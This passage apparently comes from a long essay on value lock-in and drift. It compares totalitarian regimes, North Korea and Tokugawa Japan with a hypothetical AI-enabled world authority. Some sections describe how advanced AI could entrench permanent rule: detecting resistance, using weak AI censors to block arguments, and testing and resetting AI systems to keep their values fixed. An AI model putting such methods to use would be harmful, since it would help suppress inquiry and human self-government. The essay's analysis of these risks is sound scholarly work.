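Caplan thinks these leaders lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were especially likely to notice, since they travelled. A regime can keep its future leaders from making this comparison by cutting off contact with freer countries, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and it may eventually fall so far behind that another country can remove it at little risk. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma.

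A totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma because its officials would have nothing better to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that stagnation might even make the government safer, because officials would find it easier to follow the rule "Avoid all change" than to work out which changes threatened the regime.

Caplan doesn't expect better surveillance of the public to make much difference. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real danger to the regime came from secret doubters inside the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might one day keep such people out of office. Gorbachev's case shows why a regime would want these tests, since he had seemed orthodox to the colleagues who promoted him. In a 2010 Econlib post, Caplan says that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would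 have murdered a few million people and stayed in power.

Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. He raises this to 25 per cent if the number of countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1 per cent if the number doesn't fall. These figures imply at most about a one-in-five chance of a single world state. Yet he also writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than 50 per cent, his overall estimate should be above 12 per cent, unless by world government he means a loose union of separate countries. The numbers are probably more useful for ranking the dangers than for measuring them.

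The evidence is also limited, as Caplan acknowledges. The Soviet bloc collapsed together, so he counts it as basically one case. And the officials who took state property for themselves around 1990 did not have to lose faith to do so.

Stephen Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds foreign enemies and internal resistance to the list of things that have ended such regimes. Clare argues that advanced AI could remove all of these threats. It might give one state an overwhelming military lead, detect resistance before it could organise, and pursue a dictator's goals after his death. He also says new technology could help resisters share information.

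Clare roughly estimates the risk for the next century at about 0.3 per cent. He multiplies a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone tries to establish it, and a 5 per cent chance that they succeed. His estimate is closer to Caplan's than it looks, because a risk of that size in each of ten centuries adds up to about 3 per cent. But Clare also counts cases in which one large country is permanently lost, and he is very unsure of all his inputs.

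### North Korea

The closest current case is North Korea, which the Kim family has ruled since 1948, longer than the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union. In 1974 Kim Jong Il issued Ten Principles that require unconditional obedience to his father, Kim Il Sung, the state's founder. The tenth requires people to hand down the leader's cause from generation to generation until they complete it. North Koreans memorise the principles and cite them at regular, usually weekly, meetings where they confess their own faults and criticise each other's. In 2013 the regime revised the text to require that the "Paektu bloodline", meaning the Kim family, lead for ever.

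The state also keeps a record of every family's class background, called *songbun*. Officials investigated what people's relatives had done under Japanese rule and in the Korean War, and sorted families into loyal, wavering and hostile classes. A landlord's grandchildren might be barred from joining the party or living in the capital. This is a crude version of the screening Caplan describes, because ancestry is a poor guide to what someone privately thinks. Hwang Jang-yop, a party secretary who had done much to develop the official ideology, fled to South Korea in 1997.

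Radios and televisions receive only state channels. Under a December 2020 law, courts can send people who watch South Korean films to a labour camp for up to 15 years, and can execute those who distribute them in large quantities.

In North Korea, power has passed from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011. Kim Jong Un had his uncle executed in 2013, and South Korea blamed him for the murder of his half-brother in Malaysia in 2017. He had gone to school in Switzerland in the late 1990s, but seeing a rich, free country didn't make him a liberal. Caplan may overstate how much exposure changes a future ruler, at least one whose family might not survive reform.

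His daughter, whose name outsiders believe is Kim Ju Ae, may be the next heir. She first appeared in state media in 2022 and travelled to Beijing with her father in September 2025. In February 2026 South Korea's intelligence service told legislators that she seemed to have reached the stage of being designated successor. She is probably in her early teens, and no woman has led the country. The bloodline rule doesn't exclude her, but it leaves open whether her children, who would normally belong to their father's family, could follow her.

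These controls have preserved the family's rule, the party's monopoly and the prison camps, but not the economy that Kim Il Sung built, in which the state gave most families their food. Soviet aid ended around 1991, the ration system broke down, and famine followed. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimate in *Famine in North Korea* (2007) that the famine killed between 600,000 and a million people, or 3 to 5 per cent of the population.

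People survived partly by trading, and the markets outlasted the famine. In 2009 the government tried to wipe out traders' savings by issuing a new currency and limiting how much old money each household could exchange. Prices soared, some people protested openly, and within months the government had to tolerate the markets again. In 2018 Victor Cha and Lisa Collins counted at least 436 officially approved markets. The state has since taken back some control over grain sales, but many officials now depend on bribes and trade for their income.

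The doctrine has changed too. The regime removed Marxism-Leninism from the constitution in 1992 and communism in 2009, though it later restored communism as a goal in the party's rules. Kim Il Sung started a war in 1950 to unite Korea, but his grandson abandoned unification at the end of 2023 and soon had a monument to it in Pyongyang demolished. Hereditary succession kept the family in office but didn't stop an heir from dropping one of the founder's main goals.

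The two Koreas were probably about equally rich in the early 1970s. The Bank of Korea estimates that income per person in the North was only 3.4 per cent of the South's in 2024. Isolation alone doesn't explain that gap, since much of it comes from central planning, military spending and sanctions. In 2014 a United Nations inquiry estimated that the North's political prison camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 people.

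Caplan predicts that a hermit state's neighbours will eventually overwhelm it. That hasn't happened to North Korea, partly because it has nuclear weapons and partly because China doesn't want it to collapse. China also accounts for more than nine tenths of North Korea's recorded trade, so the country is far from fully isolated, and we can learn little from its survival about how a truly closed country would do.

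### Tokugawa Japan

Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries. In the 1630s they forbade Japanese people to leave the country, on pain of death, and expelled the Portuguese, whom they associated with Christianity. Dutch merchants could trade only from a small artificial island at Nagasaki. Chinese merchants also traded at Nagasaki, and some domains dealt with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu people of the north.

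The shoguns are also famous for nearly eliminating guns. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan then chose to return to the sword. Forethought repeats a version of this story, from Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), as an example of stability that outsiders disrupted.

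Historians have doubted Perrin's account almost since his book appeared, and Conrad Totman criticised it in a 1980 review. David Howell showed in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that guns were common in the countryside, where farmers used them to hunt boar and scare animals away from crops. The authorities licensed these guns but didn't remove them, and villagers rarely fired them at officials during protests. Samurai also kept firearms. After the 1630s Japan fought no major war for two centuries, so armies had little reason to buy more guns or improve them, and this may explain most of what looks like a successful ban.

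Society changed under the shoguns as well. Merchants grew rich and lent money to lords who ranked far above them. In 1720 the shogun relaxed the ban on imported books, and some scholars began to study European medicine and astronomy. Jean-Pascal Bassino and colleagues (2019) estimate that income per person was stable between 1600 and 1721 and then rose.

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near the capital with four American warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The Dutch had warned the shogunate that he was coming, and its officials knew that Britain had defeated China in 1842, but they had no navy that could stop him. Japan signed a treaty the next year, and the shogunate fell within fifteen years of Perry's arrival. A world authority wouldn't face a foreign fleet, but it could face other surprises, and the Japanese case suggests that a warning is not enough if an institution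 has lost the means to respond.

### Banning inquiry

An institution run by AI could do much more to prevent internal drift than the Kims or the shoguns. Even with error correction and resets, an AI system might still change its values because it learned something new. Forethought describes how an institution that feared this could limit what its systems learn.

The institution could start by blocking particular arguments, such as one that regularly leads well-informed systems to conclusions that less-informed copies reject. It could build weak AI systems that recognise the argument and keep everyone else away from it. If it had to make a decision that the argument bore on, it could pick a poor but safe option. A stricter institution would avoid all unnecessary philosophy and, if it were powerful enough, stop everyone else from doing any. Forethought notes that even an incoherent set of values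 could survive this way.

The last resort would be to halt technological and social change altogether. Forethought doubts that technological progress alone would often change an institution's values. But new inventions, such as a drug that makes work feel like play, create cases the founders never considered, and someone then has to interpret the founders' wishes. Halting all change would prevent such cases from arising.

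The milder bans may be hard to enforce. A weak censor can recognise an argument it has seen before, but it might miss the same argument in a novel or a joke. A more capable censor would have to understand the argument and might find it convincing. The institution also can't know in advance which inquiries are dangerous. Catholic teaching on usury changed partly because of commerce, which few medieval popes would have thought to ban as a threat to doctrine. These difficulties would push a sufficiently frightened institution towards stopping everything.

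Bostrom considers a similar freeze as a way to keep the all-work type of agent from appearing. He says this might require a static society that banned individual experimentation and social reorganisation, and comments that "such a fossilized world seems intrinsically undesirable". He doesn't argue for this judgment, but his list of activities that give life meaning includes philosophy and scientific discovery. An authority that banned both would destroy part of what it was supposed to protect.

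### What a freeze would cost

Lost growth is the easiest cost to calculate. After two centuries, an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is about 52 times larger than it would have been if frozen at the start. The loss would matter less if the freeze came late. Forethought expects that a society with advanced AI could be extremely rich, and many people with everything they wanted might accept stagnation in exchange for security. But those who wanted to cure a disease that the frozen technology couldn't treat would still lose a great deal.

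A freeze would also make moral mistakes permanent. Suppose the founders hold 20 important moral beliefs, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 36 per cent. A successful freeze in 1452 would have kept the popes' permission for slavery in force. Forethought raises the possibility that all institutions that investigate ethics seriously would end up behaving in similar ways. If so, founders with good values would lose little by allowing inquiry, and a ban would mostly help people whose values would change under inquiry.

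Stopping all drift would also require repression, because some people will always want to experiment. If a world state imprisoned the same share of its population as the United Nations inquiry found in North Korea's political camps, it would hold roughly 25 to 40 million people. Caplan points out that drugs or genetic engineering could make a population docile enough to control with little violence. That would reduce the number of prisoners, though many people would consider it worse. Forethought adds that testing and resetting AI systems could be a moral catastrophe if the systems have interests that matter, although it might be possible to design systems that such treatment doesn't harm.

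Finally, a frozen society would be fragile. Bacteria would keep evolving resistance to its antibiotics after its scientists had stopped developing new ones. If each year carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal shock that existing tools couldn't handle, the society would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. Forethought argues that an advanced AI civilisation could survive nearly any natural disaster, for instance by using energy sources that don't need sunlight. But it would have to develop such technology before the freeze, and a society that froze too early might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

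Officials' fear of reporting bad news could add to this fragility. Caplan gives the example of Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But he notes that such regimes can respond very effectively once they take a problem seriously, as Stalin did when he made nuclear weapons the overriding priority of the Soviet economy. A regime that had banned all research could not respond this way.

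### Doubts that a freeze would last

North Korea's regime has lasted 78 years and Japan's Tokugawa shogunate lasted 265, and both societies changed during that time. A million-year freeze would have to last almost 4,000 times as long as the shogunate. Advocates of the lock-in argument reply that those societies lacked the technology needed to prevent change.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, partly accepts this reply. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he argues that rulers have failed to keep their societies from changing because rulers die, generations replace each other, governments can't monitor everything, and natural events disrupt societies. He thinks technology could remove all these obstacles, especially if people existed as software. But it might not end competition between societies, because more advanced societies could still attack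 each other. That competition might end if one power gained a decisive lead, if the powers agreed to divide up space, or if settlements in space were much easier to defend than to attack. He says he is "far from confident" in this reasoning.

Karnofsky's main doubt would apply to a central authority only if competition restarted elsewhere, for example among distant colonies beyond its control. The authority could prevent this by forbidding space settlement, but that would be a further sacrifice. Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so the question isn't really whether its control could last forever.

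The philosopher William MacAskill is more inclined to believe in lasting effects. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he adds that people may learn to modify their own minds. A religious zealot could make himself permanently certain of his faith, and officials could presumably do the same with their loyalty. They would then never change their minds, but they would also be unable to notice if they were wrong. MacAskill isn't very confident that such things will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to be worth trying to influence now.

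Complete stagnation is the most certain way to stop drift, but it also sacrifices the most. Forethought is especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Forethought is less sure that a civilisation could keep its values fixed while it goes on learning and expanding.

### Fixing only a few things

Founders could avoid many of these drawbacks by making fewer things permanent. Forethought suggests an institution that resists every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It might permanently ban some weapons and protect certain basic rights, and leave everything else open. If the founders fixed only three of their 20 beliefs, the chance that everything they fixed was right would be 86 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if they fixed all 20. Bostrom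 would likewise limit his taxes and subsidies, tolerating most all-work agents, since many would be harmless or useful, and restricting only those that threatened to crowd out everyone else.

Constitutions offer some evidence about whether such limited rules last. In 1896 the United States Supreme Court ruled that the Fourteenth Amendment, which promises equal protection of the laws, allowed segregated railway carriages. In 1954 it ruled that the same amendment, with its wording unchanged, forbade segregated schools. Most people now consider this a great improvement, but it shows that an outcome can reverse even when the procedure survives.

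A stored AI judge could prevent such reversals. MacAskill compares consulting one to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant. Such a judge would make the rules much harder to distort, but it could also have prevented the 1954 decision, because the Congress that proposed the Fourteenth Amendment had allowed segregated schools in Washington. When a rule is vague, consulting its authors makes their opinions permanent along with the rule. Founders who wanted to leave room for moral progress would have to specify the questions on which the judge should defer to later generations.

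Leaders can also use a system's procedures to abolish those procedures. In March 1933 the German parliament voted, by the two-thirds majority the constitution required, to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The Nazis had first arrested or intimidated many of their opponents, but they still found the legal procedure useful. West Germany's constitution of 1949 therefore forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. That rule has lasted 77 years so far, though the country has also had democratic allies who would have objected to its removal.

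Even a short list of prohibitions might need a large organisation to enforce it. Under a ban on engineered plagues, inspectors would have to enter biology laboratories everywhere and decide whether each new technique was dangerous. As biology advanced, they would need more knowledge and wider powers. 80,000 Hours sees this as a difficult trade-off, since totalitarians could take over institutions strong enough to prevent such catastrophes. Partial stability would therefore leave the problem of capture largely unsolved, although courts, elections and a free press would give people more chances to notice a capture and respond.

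Karnofsky describes another risk for an open society, which is that it gets repeated chances to lock itself in but may never get a chance to reopen once it has. If the chance of a permanent lock-in is 1 per cent per century, it will probably have happened within 70 centuries. To prevent this, the founders would need at least one permanent rule, against making everything else permanent. They would need it less if lock-ins tend to break down. If each locked-in society also had a 5 per cent chance per century of reopening, the world would be locked in only about a sixth of the time in the long run.

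## Is drift inside one authority better or worse than open competition?

A central authority probably can't stop all internal drift without sacrifices its founders would reject. The practical question is whether an authority that drifts would still do better than the competition it replaced, which also changes people's values.

### Futures that nobody chose

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which produces more food from a given area than hunting and gathering. Farming societies therefore had more people and tended to win fights over land with hunter-gatherers. Over thousands of years, most hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming, even though early farmers ate worse and had more diseases. The writer Jared Diamond called farming humanity's worst mistake, but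 Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody had the chance to decide.

An evolutionary future could still turn out well. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says he is asking what people would have chosen beforehand, since those who end up living in such a world will probably find it reasonable. He compares the problem to a shared pasture. If one of a hundred herders doubles his grazing, he keeps the whole gain, while all hundred share the loss of grass. Every herder has the same reason to take more, and eventually there may be no grass left.

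Assadi sees three ways to prevent this. A world government could forbid whatever gives a harmful advantage. Several powers could instead restrain each other, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s. The fishers limited licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for starting places and moved one spot each day. Each fisher had a reason to watch for trespassers, so they needed no police. Finally, defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands could do this until farmers had ships that could reach them.

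Assadi thinks an evolutionary future is unavoidable if there is no world government, no strong coordination and no strong defensive advantage, so multiplying the chances of these conditions gives its minimum probability. For example, if the chance of having no world government is 60 per cent, the chance of no strong coordination in that case is 70 per cent, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage when both are missing is 80 per cent, the minimum is about 34 per cent, provided humanity doesn't die out or lose control to AI first. If all three chances were equal, they would have to be about 20 per cent or lower to bring the minimum below 1 per cent.

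Assadi says in the interview that he isn't advocating world government. In his paper, he warns that moving towards one raises the risk of global tyranny, and suggests that coordination between states may be more promising. He also doubts that anyone can do much about the problem, because if competition shapes history more than leaders' decisions do, we should be sceptical that our own decisions can stop it.

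### A pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's safety policy is a current example of a rule loosening under competition. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

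Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Time that the change to Anthropic's commitments was understandable but a bad sign. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A more basic criticism is that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the developer, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that situation.

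Anthropic changed its own rule because it expected to fall behind its competitors. None of them had to drive it out of business first. This resembles the herders' problem, since one company would bear most of the burden of a pause while everyone would share the benefit.

A central authority could have removed this reason by making every developer pause at once. But its officials would decide which safeguards were adequate, and might relax the standard for their own reasons. When Anthropic changed its policy, outsiders could read the new version and compare it with the old one and with other companies' policies. An authority that wrote the only policy could keep it secret, and outsiders would have no other policy to compare it with.

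### Hanson on rot

Hanson objects that a world government might decay. In his Overcoming Bias post *What Makes Stuff Rot?*, he observes that competitive fields often improve while each competitor in them rises and then declines. Animals age and die, for example, but life as a whole keeps adapting. He asks whether global institutions would be more like the whole field or a single competitor. *Will World Government Rot?* leaves the question open, but raises the possibility that simple, modular institutions might last longer.

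Software is his clearest example of decay. He argues that when programmers add features or adapt to new hardware, they tie together parts that used to be separate, and each later change takes more work. Suppose that changing one part of a program has a 10 per cent chance of forcing a change in each part that depends on it. If five parts depend on each part, every change forces half a further change on average, those changes force others, and one improvement requires an average of two changes in total. If nine parts depend on each part, the average rises to ten.

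Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, describes a different problem, in which old programs fail because nobody updates them when the systems around them change. Maintenance fixes that problem, but in Hanson's account maintenance causes the decay. Both kinds of failure probably happen. But programmers have kept the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, in continuous development since 1991, and it now has tens of millions of lines of code. Hanson accepts in another Overcoming Bias post that enormous redesign effort can sometimes halt the decay, so Linux may be an exception that depends on such effort.

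Law supports his argument less well. Legal systems do accumulate rules that depend on each other, but his own example of renewal is the emperor Justinian, whose lawyers claimed in 533 to have cut three million lines of legal writing to 150,000. Justinian did this by command, without needing competition from another legal system. Napoleon also ordered a patchwork of local rules simplified into a code that borrowed from Roman law, although it took conquest to spread the code across Europe.

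The evidence on empires leans towards his view. Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) found no effect of age, but Scheffer and colleagues found one in a much larger sample. Most of those states had rivals, though, as the ageing firms did, so a lack of rivals can't explain their decay. The examples still matter because if every large institution eventually decays, a world authority will too, and it will have no rival to replace it.

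Hanson's claim that industries dominated by a few firms innovate much less is more direct evidence about competition. But two papers he cites for it are about an "inverted U", where innovation is highest at a moderate level of competition. If they are right, too much competition also reduces innovation.

Hanson admits one exception to rot. Generalist species, which can live in many environments, seem to keep their ability to adapt over immense periods. He suspects that avoiding rot takes a lot of resources, and that species that didn't devote those resources to it eventually died out. If so, even this exception depended on selection among many species. A single world authority would have to devote resources to avoiding rot without that selection pressure.

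On their podcast, Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard asks Robin Hanson what he counts as success, since "rot" is a term of disapproval. Her question matters here because the rot he describes in software and law is mainly a growing resistance to change. An authority too complicated to reform might preserve its founders' values for longer while handling everything else badly, so evidence of rot isn't necessarily evidence of internal drift.

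In his later posts, Hanson worries more about governments that work well. He invented futarchy, a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies to reach them. In the Overcoming Bias post *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might block every rival while cultural drift shrank a comfortable humanity towards extinction. But he thinks a futarchy with a long-term goal that required civilisation to survive could prevent this decline, and in *Dangers of Competent Governance* he says he can't think of a more promising solution to cultural drift. So whether Hanson prefers competition depends on the government's goal, which internal drift could change.

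### What people would lose under a bad singleton

Bostrom himself warns that people living under a bad singleton would have none of the outside help that exists today. If a state now stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, invade it or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate. Technology and science from abroad may gradually reach it, and more successful societies can inspire reform or revolution.

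East Germany shows how much such help can matter. West Germany took in those who left and showed those who stayed what they lacked. About 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, when the East German government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. After Hungary opened its border in 1989, tens of thousands more left, and by the end of the year the ruling party had lost its monopoly on power.

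But these protections mostly correct faults that make a state poor, weak or unpleasant enough to leave. They don't help if a state becomes stronger by giving up something valuable. Bostrom's non-stop workers would give their country that kind of advantage, and its neighbours would have reason to copy it, which is much how farming spread.

Bostrom suggests in passing that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it, so that people could still compare them. It is less clear whether the centre would tolerate them. China's leaders allowed market experiments in Shenzhen from 1980 and copied much of what worked. They also promised that Hong Kong would keep its own system for fifty years after 1997, but in 2020, after mass protests, they imposed a national security law under which courts have jailed many of the city's opposition politicians. They welcomed variety when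 it made the country richer but not when it challenged their control. The centre has the most reason to silence a region that shows the centre is wrong, which is also when the region is most useful as a check.

Regions would be safer if they had power of their own. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build human-level AI becomes a world government in practice. It tentatively recommends that several democracies control the project, so that if one turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it. They would agree to renegotiate the arrangement after a set number of years. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because if votes were allocated by population, the country that grew fastest could seize power, perhaps by creating digital citizens.

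Fixed votes would remove one reward for copying people, but regions could still compete for wealth and influence. If that competition rewarded non-stop work, the centre would have to restrain it. A region strong enough to defy the centre is close to being a rival, so an authority that protected its regions well might no longer be a singleton.

### Speed, direction, reversal and notice

It isn't clear that an authority would drift more slowly than competitors, because the speed of change varies widely in both cases. Farming took thousands of years to replace hunting and gathering, while Bostrom's uploads could marginalise the hobbyists in about four years. Among institutions, the Soviet party broke several founding promises within fifteen years, whereas some Church teachings lasted for centuries. An authority may also just postpone competition. Assadi points out that a world government that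 broke up after a million years would have ruled for a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable.

The direction of open competition is easier to predict than that of drift inside an authority, because wealth, numbers and military strength usually help competitors. Competition also rewards some good things, since healthy and educated people tend to produce more. But Assadi argues that success in competition and moral worth are different properties, and that we have no reason to expect them to match perfectly. Contests for office are less predictable, so an authority's founders would find it harder to know what to guard against.

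Competition can be as hard to reverse as a dictatorship. Once farming had multiplied the population, the land could no longer feed everyone on wild food, and any group that gave up farming on its own risked losing its territory. A central authority could undo a mistake with a single order, but nobody outside could make it do so. It is also risky to wait until competition has clearly gone wrong before creating an authority, because by then, as Assadi notes, competition may have changed what the people in charge want.

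People are more likely to notice an error if they can see others living differently. This gives competition an advantage as long as some variety survives. That variety may not last, since people who have come to love non-stop work won't see its spread as a loss. An authority can make errors even harder to notice by controlling what people know about the past.

Slow drift can carry a society further than fast drift if nothing corrects it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that we measure in points how far a society has moved from its founders' values. Rivalry pushes each competing state 5 points further away every year, but each state also learns from its neighbours and corrects a tenth of its total distance. The states settle at 50 points, where the push and the correction balance. A single authority moves only half a point a year, but nothing corrects it, so it reaches 50 points after a century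 and 500 after a thousand years.

Suppose instead that states copy whichever neighbour is strongest, and that the strongest way of life lies 400 points from the founders' values. If the states close a tenth of the remaining gap each year, they move more than 200 points from the founders' values in seven years. The authority would take more than 400 years to move as far. Whether competition is worse than slow drift therefore depends heavily on whether it corrects or rewards the loss of what people value.

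How far the authority drifts also depends on whether its yearly steps all go in the same direction. If each half-point step is equally likely to lead away from the founders' values or back towards them, the typical distance after n years is half the square root of n, so drifting 50 points would take about 10,000 years instead of 100 years. An authority that promoted the wrong people every year would therefore drift much faster than one whose values changed at random, which might stay close to its founders' values for a very long time.
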